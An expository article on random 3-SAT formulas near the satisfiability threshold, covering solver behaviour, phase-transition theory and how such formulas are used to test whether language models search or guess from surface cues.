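# Random 3-SAT near the satisfiability threshold as a test of language models

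## Random 3-SAT formulas and how a language model is tested on them

The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a logical formula's variables makes the whole formula true. A computer program builds random 3-SAT formulas by drawing short constraints at random. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have used these formulas to find out where their solving programs slow down. More recently, researchers have given the same formulas to large language models, which are programs trained to continue text, to find out whether a model works its way to an answer or picks one from surface features of the question.

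### Formulas, assignments and witnesses

A variable, such as x, takes the value true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, where ¬x is true exactly when x is false. A clause joins literals with "or" (∨), so one true literal is enough to make the clause true. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) joins clauses with "and", so it is true only when every clause is true. In a 3-CNF formula each clause has exactly three literals, and 3-SAT is SAT restricted to 3-CNF formulas.

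An assignment gives every variable a value. A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment makes all its clauses true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. An assignment that makes every clause true is called a witness, and anyone can check it against each clause in turn. But evidence that a formula is unsatisfiable has to rule out every assignment, and may be very long. The decision version of the problem requires only the label, "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", while the search version also requires a witness when one exists.

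Three variables are enough to show how much can hang on one symbol. They allow eight patterns of signs, and so eight different clauses:

(x ∨ y ∨ z), (x ∨ y ∨ ¬z), (x ∨ ¬y ∨ z), (x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z),
(¬x ∨ y ∨ z), (¬x ∨ y ∨ ¬z), (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z), (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z).

Each of the eight clauses is false under exactly one of the eight assignments, and each excludes a different one, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The third clause, for instance, fails only when x is false, y is true and z is false. Removing the third clause makes that assignment the only one that satisfies the formula. Changing ¬y to y in the third clause also makes the formula satisfiable, although it still has eight clauses over three variables (one of them now occurs twice). Someone who compared this formula with the original by length or general look would have no reason to label them differently. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang,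 Chen and Chen, 2026) builds a test on this property, using pairs of formulas that differ minimally and have opposite labels.

### Drawing formulas at random

To produce a random formula, a generator first fixes the number of variables n and the number of clauses m. For each clause it picks three different variables at random and negates each of them with probability one half. Ten variables allow 120 choices of three, with eight sign patterns for each, which makes 960 possible clauses. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, draw their clauses with replacement, so the same clause can turn up twice in one formula. (With three variables and more than eight clauses it has to.)

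Whether a random 3-SAT formula is satisfiable depends mainly on its clause-to-variable ratio, α = m/n. Each clause excludes one eighth of all assignments, so a formula with low α usually has a satisfying assignment and one with high α usually has none. For very large formulas, the change from almost surely satisfiable to almost surely unsatisfiable happens at α ≈ 4.267, the satisfiability threshold.

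3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly and that every other problem with this property can be translated efficiently into 3-SAT. A fast method for solving all 3-SAT formulas would therefore solve all those problems quickly too. NP-completeness concerns only the worst case. If no such method exists, every algorithm takes infeasibly long on infinitely many formulas, but a particular formula may still be trivial to solve.

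How hard random formulas are depends on how one draws them. Cook and Mitchell (1997), in *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem*, describe an older model that includes each possible literal in each clause independently with a fixed probability, so clauses vary in length. Goldberg's 1979 analysis implied that a standard solver handles such formulas in polynomial time on average. Franco and Paull then showed that, for large n, a constant number of randomly guessed assignments will almost always include one that satisfies the formula, so nearly any method would have done well. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, used clauses of fixed length and found a range of clause-to-variable ratios in which the computation the solver needs rises steeply. A language model's high score on random formulas likewise means little unless one knows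 how hard the formulas were.

### How a solver searches

Most exact solvers descend from DPLL, a procedure of 1962 that takes its name from Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It is a backtracking solver, and a formula with five variables and seven clauses is enough to show it at work:

1. (¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ d)
2. (¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ e)
3. (¬c ∨ ¬d ∨ ¬e)
4. (¬b ∨ c ∨ d)
5. (¬b ∨ c ∨ ¬d)
6. (b ∨ c ∨ d)
7. (a ∨ b ∨ e)

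Suppose the solver takes the variables in alphabetical order and tries true first. It chooses a = true, which satisfies clause 7 and leaves two live literals in each of clauses 1 and 2. No other value is forced yet, so it chooses b = true and then c = true. Now clause 1 can hold only if d is true, and clause 2 only if e is true, so the solver sets both to true. Making a clause's only live literal true in this way is called unit propagation. But clause 3 requires at least one of c, d and e to be false, and all three are true, so the solver has reached a conflict.

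The solver undoes its last choice and tries c = false. Clause 4 now forces d to be true, clause 5 forces it to be false, and there is a second conflict. Both values of c have failed, so the solver goes back one choice further and sets b = false. It tries c = true again and runs into clauses 1, 2 and 3 exactly as before, a third conflict. With c = false, clause 6 forces d to be true and every clause holds. The witness is a = true, b = false, c = false, d = true, with e free. Had every branch ended in a conflict, including those with a = false, the solver would have returned "unsatisfiable", and the full tree of failed branches would have been its justification. (The textbook version has one further rule, for variables that occur with only one sign. It makes no difference here.)

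The third conflict was wasted work, because b had nothing to do with the conflict between clauses 1, 2 and 3. Conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, avoids this kind of waste. After the first conflict, a CDCL solver works out which choices caused it. It combines clauses 3 and 2, one of which contains e and the other ¬e, into (¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d). It then combines this with clause 1, which contains d, to get (¬a ∨ ¬c). The new clause follows from the old ones, so the solver can add it to the formula. The solver then jumps back past b to the choice of a, where the learned clause immediately forces c to be false. Trying b = true leads to a conflict between clauses 4 and 5, from which the solver learns (¬b ∨ c). That forces b to be false, and the witness follows. The run has two conflicts instead of three, a trivial saving on seven clauses, but on larger formulas one learned clause can rule out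 many branches.

Each of those combinations of two clauses is a resolution step. When a CDCL solver returns "unsatisfiable", the steps that produced its learned clauses form a resolution proof, which is a sequence of these steps ending in a contradiction. Researchers usually measure a solver's effort by counting its choices (also called branches or decisions) or its conflicts, because these counts don't depend on the computer's speed.

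Local search programs such as WalkSAT are an alternative to backtracking. They start from a random assignment, pick a clause that it violates, flip one of the variables in that clause, and repeat. Cook and Mitchell report that these programs often find satisfying assignments much faster than DPLL does. Local search cannot prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, because a satisfying assignment may exist that it failed to find. A language model that reasons in text could in principle imitate either method, but only backtracking would justify an answer of "unsatisfiable".

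### From formula to score

To test a language model, researchers first generate formulas at a series of clause-to-variable ratios, α. Hazra and colleagues cover α from 1 to 11 with three to ten variables. With ten variables, they increase α in steps of 0.1 up to 6, adding one clause at each step. A solver then labels each formula as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Both Hazra and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use MiniSat, a CDCL solver. Hazra and colleagues also use a second program to count each formula's satisfying assignments, since a formula with many of them may be easier to satisfy by luck.

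*BeyondBench* (2025), a collection of freshly generated reasoning problems, makes its random formulas without a solver by fixing a hidden assignment and then generating only clauses that this assignment satisfies. This guarantees a witness at any size, but it also makes every formula satisfiable, so asking only for the label tests nothing. The signs in the clauses can also give information about the hidden assignment. For any three variables, the assignment satisfies seven of the eight sign patterns, and each variable has the sign that agrees with its hidden value in four of those seven. If the generator draws evenly among the permitted clauses, setting each variable to match its more frequent sign gives a better than random guess at the witness. Formulas that are drawn first and then labelled by a solver have no hidden assignment to bias their signs.

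The plainest way to present a formula to a model is as a list of clauses in which numbers stand for variables and a minus sign for negation, so that [−3, 1, −4] means "not 3, or 1, or not 4". Hazra and colleagues also turn each formula into a puzzle about a restaurant order, in which each dish is a variable and each guest is a clause. A guest who likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie is content if the order includes nachos or ratatouille, or leaves out pie. The model has to sort the dishes into two lists so that every guest is content, or return both lists empty if no order can satisfy them all. The puzzle has the same logic as the formula, and is very unlikely to appear in a model's training text.

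The model then answers without a code interpreter or a solver. This restriction is essential because a solver would otherwise do the search for the model. When Hazra and colleagues had a model only translate the puzzle into clauses and pass them to MiniSat, accuracy was about 100 per cent at every ratio. For the same reason, they exclude methods in which an outside program keeps the search tree and calls the model for suggestions. Zhang and colleagues ask the model to work step by step and then give the label, the number of branches, the number of conflicts and, for a satisfiable formula, the value of each variable. The model reports the two counts itself, so they may not describe what it did.

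A script scores the answer, so small choices in the answer format matter. In the prompts of Hazra and colleagues, an empty answer means "unsatisfiable". In one transcript they print, a model outlines DPLL, says the task is impractical by hand, and returns an empty answer. The script scores this the same way as a considered verdict of "unsatisfiable", and at high ratios, where most formulas are unsatisfiable, giving up will usually count as correct. Zhang and colleagues' prompt requires the label in words, which distinguishes the two cases at least when the model admits it has given up.

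If the answer includes an assignment, the script substitutes it into the clauses to check that it satisfies them all. A guess is much less likely to pass this check than to match the correct label. A coin flip gets the label right half the time. A random assignment satisfies any one clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies all 43 clauses of a random ten-variable formula at α = 4.3 about once in three hundred attempts. The script can't check an answer of "unsatisfiable" this way and can only compare it with MiniSat's label.

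None of this needs a human grader, and the supply of questions has no practical limit. The number of possible formulas also makes it unlikely that a model succeeds by recalling memorised answers. There are about 10⁷⁵ ways to choose 43 different clauses from the 960 that ten variables allow. Even if formulas that differ only in the names and signs of their variables count as the same, more than 10⁶⁵ remain. The argument fails for the smallest formulas, because three variables allow only 255 non-empty sets of clauses, all of them satisfiable except the full set of eight. Hazra and colleagues add that they published neither their formulas nor their generator before the study came out. They do suspect that SAT appeared in the training data of every model they tested, because the models readily mention DPLL and backtracking. So a model may well have learned methods, or which formulas tend to be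 satisfiable, though it cannot have stored the individual answers.

Researchers can therefore choose any ratio α and compare a model's behaviour with a solver's on the same formulas. In the curve that Cook and Mitchell reproduce for formulas of fifty variables, DPLL needs few steps below a ratio of about 3, a moderate number above 6, and the most in between, near the ratio at which half the formulas are satisfiable. For larger formulas, this hardness peak lies close to α = 4.26. Researchers can then ask whether anything in a language model's behaviour, such as its accuracy or the length of its reasoning, peaks or dips at the same ratio. It is unclear whether such a pattern would show that the model is searching, because the ratio is also least useful there for guessing whether a formula is satisfiable.

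## Why solvers slow down near a ratio of 4.26

A year before Mitchell, Selman and Levesque published their curves for 3-SAT, Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991) argued more generally, in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, that NP-complete problems have at least one "order parameter", a quantity that varies from instance to instance. They argued that the hard instances occur at a critical value of this parameter, which separates instances with very different properties. They hoped that such transitions would help to distinguish NP-complete problems from those with a fast general method. 2-SAT, in which every clause has two literals, counts against that hope because it shows that an abrupt transition is not enough to make formulas hard. Random 2-SAT formulas switch abruptly from satisfiable to unsatisfiable at α = 1, yet a program can solve 2-SAT in time proportional to the length of the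 formula.

### What the solvers did

The order parameter for random 3-SAT is the ratio of clauses to variables, α. Mitchell and colleagues found that the work DPLL needs to solve 50-variable formulas peaks near the crossover point, the ratio at which half of the formulas of a given size are satisfiable. According to Cook and Mitchell, longer clauses produce the same pattern, but the peak is much higher and occurs at a larger ratio.

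Crawford and Auton (1996), in *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*, took the measurements to larger formulas. Their solver, Tableau, is a DPLL program that prefers to branch on variables whose values will force many others. They counted branch points, the places where the program has to try both values of a variable, and averaged over 1,000 formulas for each size:

| Variables (n) | Mean branch points near the crossover point | Mean branch points at α = 10 |
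|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 1,268 | 8.3 |
| 300 | 44,646 | 24 |

Near the crossover point, the count doubles with every 19.5 additional variables, compared with every 68.2 at α = 10. For a formula with 300 variables, Tableau's count is therefore about 1,900 times as high near the crossover point as at α = 10, although the formula at α = 10 has more than twice as many clauses.

To look for hard formulas below the peak, Crawford and Auton generated a million formulas of 200 variables at each of several ratios between 1.8 and 3. The hardest of these was many times easier than the easiest unsatisfiable formula they had found near the crossover point, which took 305 branch points. Satisfiable formulas near the crossover point varied far more in difficulty than unsatisfiable ones. One took only 9 branch points, presumably because Tableau happened to find a satisfying assignment almost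 immediately.

Because unsatisfiable formulas take more work, mean effort peaks slightly past the point where half the formulas are satisfiable. In Crawford and Auton's raw data for 200 variables, the satisfiable share falls from 55 per cent at 850 clauses to 41 per cent at 859, while the mean number of branches still rises from 1,238 to 1,304.

### Why the effort peaks in the middle

A backtracking solver wastes time when it makes a choice that leaves no solution, because it must search everything below that choice before undoing it. Its effort depends on how often it makes such choices and how far it gets before each one fails. At low α, nearly every choice leaves some solution intact, so the solver rarely has to backtrack. At high α, there is usually no solution, but each branch reaches a contradiction after a few steps. Near the crossover point, most branches contain no solution, and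 the solver has to follow them a long way down before reaching a contradiction.

A short calculation shows how the depth changes. Suppose the solver has given values to a fraction f of the variables, without looking at the clauses. A clause is down to two live literals if exactly one of its variables has a value and that value makes its literal false. The probability of this is 3f(1 − f)² × ½. Multiplying by the αn clauses and dividing by the (1 − f)n variables that are still open gives

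(3/2) · α · f(1 − f)

two-literal clauses per open variable. These clauses form a random 2-SAT formula, so in a large formula they almost surely contradict each other once this number exceeds 1. Unit propagation is good at exposing such contradictions, because in a two-literal clause one false literal immediately forces the other to be true.

At α = 10 the number passes 1 when the solver has set 7 per cent of the variables. At α = 4.26 it passes 1 at 19 per cent, and at α = 3 at 33 per cent. Below α = 8/3 it never passes 1, and a solver that sets variables blindly may set them all without meeting a contradiction. These percentages are too high for a solver like Tableau, which chooses variables so that contradictions come sooner. But they show why failed branches are so much deeper at 4.26 than at 10.

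In *Degrees of Freedom for Critical Random 2-SAT*, Basse-O'Connor and Skjøtt (2025) measure how many variables one can fix arbitrarily without affecting whether the formula is satisfiable. For random 2-SAT with n variables, this number grows like n^(1/2) below the threshold but only like n^(1/3) at the threshold. With a million variables, that would be roughly 1,000 against 100. An earlier study found n^(2/3) for random 3-SAT below α = 3.145. The number at the 3-SAT threshold is unknown, so the 2-SAT result only suggests a similar drop there.

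### Counting solutions

A given assignment satisfies all m clauses of a random formula with probability (7/8)^m. There are 2^n assignments, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is

E = 2^n · (7/8)^m.

Gamarnik (2025), in *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel*, gives the general form for clauses of K literals, with 1 − 1/2^K in place of 7/8. The probability that a formula has any solution at all can't exceed the expected number of solutions. Setting E = 1 and taking logarithms gives

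α = ln 2 / ln(8/7) ≈ 5.19.

Above a ratio of 5.19, E shrinks exponentially as n grows, so large formulas are almost surely unsatisfiable. The satisfiability threshold therefore cannot be higher than 5.19. Most large formulas just below 5.19 also have no solutions, so the bound does not guarantee that formulas below it are satisfiable.

The mean number of solutions is a poor guide to the typical formula. With 75 variables and 320 clauses (α = 4.267), the expected number of solutions is 2^75 · (7/8)^320, or about 10,000. Yet more than four in ten such formulas have no solution, by interpolation from Crawford and Auton's counts. The rest have about 18,000 solutions each on average, and even that average is raised by a minority with very many.

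Solutions are spread so unevenly across formulas because they tend to occur in groups. Flipping one variable in a solution gives another solution unless some clause is made true by that variable alone. Of the seven sign patterns that satisfy a clause, one makes a given literal the only true one, so each clause containing the variable depends on it with probability 1/7. A variable occurs in 3α clauses on average, so in a large formula the chance that none of them depends on it is about e^(−3α/7), which is 16 per cent at α = 4.267. A solution of a 75-variable formula therefore has about a dozen others one flip away, and many of those flips can be combined. Since a formula with one solution usually has a great many, a large share of formulas must have none for the mean to be 10,000.

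For long clauses, the gap between the bound from E and the threshold is smaller relative to the threshold, but it does not disappear. *The asymptotic k-SAT threshold* (2013) gives the threshold that physicists predict for clauses of k literals as 2^k ln 2 − ½(1 + ln 2), plus an error that vanishes as k grows. Setting E = 1 gives approximately 2^k ln 2 − ½ ln 2, which is too high by half a clause per variable. For 3-SAT, the gap is about 0.92.

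### How well 4.267 is established

Mathematicians have proved little about the exact location of the 3-SAT threshold. In 1999 Friedgut showed that for every clause length of three or more, the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable becomes abrupt as n grows, but his theorem allows the ratio at which this happens to vary with n. Ding, Sly and Sun (2015) proved that for long enough clauses the ratio converges to a constant, and that the physicists' value for this constant is right. It is unknown how long the clauses must be, and Basse-O'Connor and Skjøtt list the remaining clause lengths above two as an open problem. For 3-SAT, Mézard and Zecchina (2002), in *The random K-satisfiability problem*, give 3.26 and 4.506 as the lower and upper bounds proved by then. The upper bound comes from Dubois, Boufkhad and Mandler, in *Typical random 3-SAT formulae and the satisfiability threshold*.

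The value 4.267 comes from the cavity method, which physicists developed for disordered materials. Roughly, one removes a variable from a very large formula, works out how its neighbours would behave without it, and looks for a description of the whole formula that stays the same when the variable is put back. The calculation assumes that certain neighbouring variables are uncorrelated once the variable between them is removed. Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina (2006), in *Threshold values of Random K-SAT from the cavity method*, restated the calculation without the physics and checked its assumptions for consistency. They call the calculation heuristic and present 4.267 as a conjecture.

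Lundow and Markström (2017), in *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT*, dispute the third decimal of the cavity-method value, 4.26675. They used MiniSat to test whether formulas were satisfiable, with up to four million formulas at each ratio between 4.2 and 4.3 and sizes up to 375 variables. The crossover point fell from 4.2897 at n = 100 to 4.2661 at n = 200, which is below the cavity value, and to 4.2621 at n = 300. If it keeps falling as n grows, the threshold is at most 4.262. Nobody has proved that it must keep falling, but Lundow and Markström know of no natural problem of this type in which it fails to.

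The dispute hardly matters for experiments with language models, because the difference between 4.262 and 4.267 is about a third of a clause in a formula with 75 variables.

### Clusters of solutions

The cavity method also suggests that at low α most solutions form one connected mass, in which a series of small changes leads from any solution to any other. As α rises toward the threshold, the mass breaks up into many clusters. Two solutions in different clusters disagree on a number of variables proportional to n, so no series of small changes leads from one to the other without violating clauses. Gamarnik states a theorem establishing this clustering for clauses of eight or more literals, with only an exponentially small share of solutions outside the clusters. *Message passing in random satisfiability problems* divides the satisfiable range for 3-SAT into an "Easy-SAT" and a "Hard-SAT"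 phase on this basis.

Random XOR-SAT, in which each clause fixes whether an odd or even number of its variables are true, is a good counterexample to the idea that the clusters cause the hardness peak. As Lundow and Markström point out, its solutions cluster in the same way, yet the elimination method for linear equations solves it in polynomial time. Clustering may well obstruct some search methods, especially those that move by small changes, but it does not make a problem hard for every method.

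### Small formulas

All the values near 4.26 describe large formulas, whereas the language-model tests of Hazra and colleagues use at most ten variables. With so few variables the crossover point lies higher. Crawford and Auton summarised their measurements for 20 to 300 variables with the formula

α = 4.258 + 58.26 · n^(−5/3).

At n = 75 this gives 4.30, close to the 4.31 interpolated from their raw counts for 60 and 80 variables. At n = 300 it gives 4.262, which agrees with the much larger samples of Lundow and Markström. It gives 5.51 when extended down to n = 10.

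That last value is probably too high. Crawford and Auton noted that their equation needs a further correction for small formulas, and this correction is large for three variables. A three-variable formula is unsatisfiable exactly when it contains all eight possible clauses, and the chance of that passes one half between the 19th and 20th random draws, but their equation predicts 41 clauses. At n = 20, the equation is off by only about one clause (93 predicted, 92 measured).

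Crawford and Auton's simpler straight-line fit, m = 4.24n + 5.55, is more accurate for small n. It gives 18 clauses for three variables and 48 for ten, or α = 4.8. Linear interpolation between the exact value at n = 3 and the measured one at n = 20 gives about 49 clauses at n = 10, or α = 4.9. The expected number of solutions also makes a ratio of 5.5 look doubtful. At n = 10 and m = 55 it is only 0.66, so if half the formulas were satisfiable, they would average just 1.3 solutions each, which seems too few because solutions tend to come in groups. At m = 49 the average would be 2.9. A crossover point near 4.9 seems the best guess for ten variables, so a dip in a model's accuracy at exactly 4.26 would be at the wrong ratio for formulas of that size.

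The transition is also less sharp in small formulas. With 20 variables, Crawford and Auton found that the satisfiable share falls from 60 to 36 per cent as α rises from 4.4 to 4.85. With 200 variables, an increase of 0.045 in α lowers the share by 14 percentage points. Lundow and Markström measured how far α has to rise for the share to drop from 65 to 35 per cent. Their fitted line gives a rise of about 0.17 for 100 variables and 0.07 for 375.

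Extending a smooth curve through such measurements to infinitely many variables is not a reliable way to find the threshold. Lundow and Markström tried this with 2-SAT, whose threshold is known to be 1. Their curve fitted the crossover points for 100 to 250 variables well but gave a threshold of 1.15. They raise a related objection to Crawford and Auton's formula. Wilson proved in 2002 that the ratio at which a given percentage of formulas are satisfiable can approach the threshold faster than n^(−1/2) for at most one percentage, and the data suggest that 50 per cent is not that exception. Crawford and Auton's power of −5/3 therefore describes formulas of 20 to 300 variables but is not a law for larger ones.

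The peak in effort shrinks as the number of variables falls, which is an even bigger problem for tests on ten variables. Near the crossover point, Tableau needed an average of 15 branch points at n = 75, 6.5 at n = 50 and 2.5 at n = 25. With 20 variables its recorded averages are 1 or 2, so for a solver this good there is hardly a peak left. These counts slightly understate Tableau's effort, because they leave out the work it does before each branching, when it tries out many variables and follows the consequences. A plain DPLL procedure builds larger trees, but on ten variables a solver's effort still varies within narrow limits. We should therefore not expect a model that searches to show anything like the spike in curves for 200 variables.

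### Solvers that peak elsewhere or not at all

Cook and Mitchell conjectured that every reasonable complete method, meaning one that can also prove a formula unsatisfiable, would show at least roughly the same rise and fall in effort around the crossover point. Coarfa, Demopoulos and colleagues (2003), in *Random 3-SAT*, tested this on three solvers that work in quite different ways. Earlier studies mostly kept n fixed and varied α, which shows how effort changes with α but not whether it grows polynomially or exponentially with n. Coarfa and colleagues instead kept α fixed, at values up to 15, and increased n, taking the median running time over at least 100 formulas for each combination.

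The running time of GRASP, a CDCL solver, changed from polynomial to exponential growth at about α = 3.8. The exponent then increased until α = 4.26 and declined after that. For CPLEX, a commercial optimiser that treats the formula as a set of linear inequalities over whole numbers, the change came at about α = 3. CUDD builds a compact diagram of all the satisfying assignments and then checks whether the diagram is empty. Its running time was already exponential at α = 0.5 and did not peak near the crossover point. The diagrams were largest at about α = 2.

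The result for CUDD makes sense because, while a solver that stops at the first solution benefits from having many, CUDD has to represent all of them, so having few constraints doesn't make a formula easier for it. The hardness peak at 4.26 is thus a feature of a large family of search methods, and Cook and Mitchell's conjecture looks too broad.

Even for DPLL programs, the difficulty starts well before most formulas become unsatisfiable. As the solver sets variables in a satisfiable formula, a bad choice can leave a mixture of two-literal and three-literal clauses that has no solution. Coarfa and colleagues cite work by Achlioptas, Beame and Molloy, who showed that refuting certain mixtures takes exponential time and that one DPLL solver therefore needs exponential time at α = 3.81. Choosing variables better raises the ratio at which the slowdown begins. A simple rule that favours the shortest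 clauses keeps the running time linear up to about α = 3.

Poor choices can also make a solver extremely slow on occasional formulas at ratios where most are easy. Gent and Walsh (1996) found some that were harder than any they met near the crossover point. Their DPLL solver picked variables in an order fixed in advance, more or less at random. Crawford and Auton found no such formulas with Tableau and suspected that the fixed order explained the difficulty. A language model that works through x₁, x₂, x₃ in turn would resemble Gent and Walsh's solver more than Tableau, so a few very long attempts at low α would not prove that it had stopped searching.

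In *On the Empirical Time Complexity of Random 3-SAT at the Phase Transition*, Mu and Hoos (2015) ran three local search programs, including WalkSAT, on formulas from the transition region. The median running time grew only polynomially with n over the sizes they tested. These programs can't prove a formula unsatisfiable, so the result applies only to finding satisfying assignments. On satisfiable formulas, a model that guessed an assignment and repaired it might slow down much less near 4.26 than one that backtracked.

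### Above the threshold

Formulas far above the threshold are easy only in comparison with those near it. A DPLL or CDCL run that ends in "unsatisfiable" amounts to a resolution proof, so the length of the shortest resolution proof is a lower bound on the running time of any such program. Beame and colleagues use this bound in *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF*. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that for random formulas at a fixed high ratio, the length of the shortest proof grows exponentially with n. Coarfa and colleagues state that the theorem applies to 3-SAT above α = 5.2.

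The underlying reason is that a random formula contains no small contradiction, so a solver cannot prove it unsatisfiable from a handful of clauses. Lundow and Markström describe a result from the same work showing that the smallest unsatisfiable part of a random unsatisfiable formula involves at least a certain fraction of all the variables. This fraction falls as α rises, so the contradiction becomes more compact and proofs become shorter, but at any fixed α the size of the contradiction still grows in proportion to n.

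Crawford and Auton's measurements at α = 10 fit this well. The mean rose from 24 branch points for 300 variables to 26,376 for 1,000 variables, about as many as for a formula with 275 to 300 variables at the crossover point. Coarfa and colleagues therefore prefer "easy–hard–less-hard" to the usual "easy–hard–easy". They also report a matching upper bound by Beame and colleagues, in which the exponent for one variant of DPLL is proportional to n/α, so doubling α allows about twice as many variables for the same effort. α would have to increase in proportion to n to avoid exponential growth altogether.

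The lower bound applies to every method whose reasoning amounts to resolution, including DPLL and CDCL. It does not apply to the linear-inequality techniques of CPLEX or the diagrams of CUDD, which can take steps that would each require many resolution steps to reproduce. A language model that refutes a formula by writing out a backtracking search is also subject to the bound, so on a large enough formula its text would have to be exponentially long. At 75 variables the search is still short if the model branches as well as Tableau, which averages 15 branch points near the crossover point.

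## Which ways of answering produce which curves

A language model's accuracy may dip near the crossover point because the model searches and, like a solver, struggles most there. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, points out that a model could produce the same dip by using the clause-to-variable ratio as a cue. The accuracy curves of six idealised answerers show how far such ambiguities go. These curves follow from elementary probability and, for the answerers that search, from measurements of solvers. Below, p(α) is the share of random formulas at ratio α that are satisfiable, for a fixed number of variables n, and accuracy is the share of correct labels.

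### Answering without search

A model that always answers "satisfiable" has accuracy p(α), the fraction of formulas that are satisfiable, which falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as α rises and does not rise again. A weaker bias gives a gentler slope. If a model answers "satisfiable" with probability q regardless of the formula, its accuracy is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). This falls from about 0.8 to about 0.2 when q = 0.8, and stays at one half when q = 0.5. All these curves pass through one half at the crossover point, where p = 1/2.

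The ratio-only rule gives the answer "satisfiable" below the crossover point and "unsatisfiable" above it. If p is the probability that a formula at a given ratio is satisfiable, the rule's accuracy is the larger of p and 1 − p. Accuracy is therefore nearly perfect at both ends of the ratio range and falls to one half at the crossover point, close to where solvers need the most computation. Applying the rule requires only a rough count of clauses and variables.

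The width of the dip helps show whether a model is using the rule. By Lundow and Markström's measurements, the rule's accuracy with 100 variables is below 0.65 only in a band about 0.17 wide in α, so a much wider dip at that size would need another explanation. Small formulas would also reveal a model that had only memorised the number 4.26, because their crossover point is higher. With 20 variables, such a model would switch to "unsatisfiable" too early, and at α = 4.4, where 60 per cent of these formulas are satisfiable, it would be right only 40 per cent of the time.

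Other surface cues can make the dip shallower. For *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012) generated 1,000 formulas at the crossover point for each of 21 sizes between 100 and 600 variables. They trained a classifier on 61 quickly computed features, leaving out any that might solve the formula outright. It labelled between 68 and 76 per cent of unseen formulas correctly, and its accuracy showed no sign of falling on larger ones. A decision tree with three leaves and only two features still exceeded 65 per cent. One feature is the balance of positive and negative literals, which is easy to count. The other comes from solving a relaxed version of the formula in which variables may take fractional values, and a language model could hardly do that immediately. Even so, accuracy of 0.7 at the crossover point does not rule out an answerer that never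 tries an assignment.

### Answering by search

The crudest genuine search checks all 2^n assignments in random order and stops at the first that works. Suppose the formula has S solutions. They split the other 2^n − S assignments into S + 1 runs, one before each solution and one after the last. All the runs have the same expected length, (2^n − S)/(S + 1). The search goes through the first run and then makes one more check, so the expected number of checks is

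(2^n + 1)/(S + 1).

An unsatisfiable formula takes 2^n checks. Adding a clause can remove solutions but never create them, so the number of checks can only rise with α. With ten variables, substituting the expected number of solutions for S gives about 4 checks at α = 1, 14 at α = 2, 52 at α = 3 and 174 at α = 4. The true averages are somewhat higher because solutions are spread unevenly across formulas. By α = 8 the average is at least 1,000 of a possible 1,024. The curve rises to a plateau instead of peaking like a backtracking solver's, and accuracy is perfect throughout.

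This method is impractical for 75 variables, which allow about 4 × 10²² assignments. But a more sophisticated program can also have a plateau. The diagram-building program CUDD adds clauses one at a time, and its diagram is largest after about the first 2n, so Coarfa and colleagues found that later clauses made little difference to how fast its running time grew with n. *Phase Transition Behavior in Knowledge Compilation* (2020) reports on several other programs that represent all of a formula's solutions at once. Most of them produced their largest representations at about α = 1.8, well below the crossover point.

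A backtracking solver's effort peaks near the crossover point, but whether its accuracy dips there depends on how many steps it may take. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) includes a run of Glucose, a CDCL solver, on 8,000 formulas with 100 or 200 variables and ratios from 3 to 6. The typical number of conflicts was higher for ratios between 4 and 4.5 than at either end of the range. No formula reached the limit of two million conflicts, so accuracy would have been 1 at every ratio.

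A tight limit on search produces a very different curve. If Crawford and Auton's solver Tableau were stopped after 300 branch points on 200-variable formulas, it would finish none of the unsatisfiable ones near the crossover point, where the easiest they reported needed 305. It would finish almost all formulas below α = 3 and at α = 10, where the mean is 8.3 branch points. If unfinished formulas count as wrong, accuracy falls from nearly 1 to one half or less as α increases, then recovers.

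The depth of this dip also depends on what the solver outputs when it runs out of steps. If it defaults to "unsatisfiable", it gets every unfinished unsatisfiable formula right, and its only errors are the satisfiable formulas it didn't finish. If it defaults to "satisfiable", its only errors are the unsatisfiable formulas it didn't finish. A model could also search until it runs out of space and then guess from the ratio, in which case its dip near the crossover point would have two causes.

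### Search with mistakes

A language model, unlike Tableau, can make a slip at any step. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and a single slip spoils the answer, a search of T steps succeeds with probability

(1 − ε)^T.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states as a proposition about reasoning in general that if each step fails independently with probability ε, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, a search of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.90 and one of 2,000 steps with probability 0.14. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves this formula for the length at which success drops to one half, which is ln(0.5)/ln(1 − ε), or 693 steps when ε = 0.001.

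Accuracy is therefore lowest where the search is longest. If each of Tableau's branch points counts as one step, then with 200 variables and ε = 0.001, accuracy would be 0.99 at α = 10 and 0.28 near the crossover point, where the mean is 1,268 branch points. The average accuracy over formulas would be higher than 0.28, because shorter searches would raise it more than longer ones would lower it. With 75 variables, the mean is 15 branch points and the dip in accuracy would be only about one and a half percentage points, too small to see in most experiments. A model would probably write out several steps for every branch point, which would deepen the dip.

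The assumption of a constant, independent error rate is doubtful. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and had them keep a running sum of the numbers for the words they were shown, which required no planning. Accuracy on single steps fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, models made more new errors. Models that reason before they answer did not show this effect. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of models on long tasks with tools, also found that success rates fell more steeply than the formula predicts for most of its ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8 per cent of short tasks. For tasks four times as long, the formula predicts 33 per cent, but the model completed only 22 per cent.

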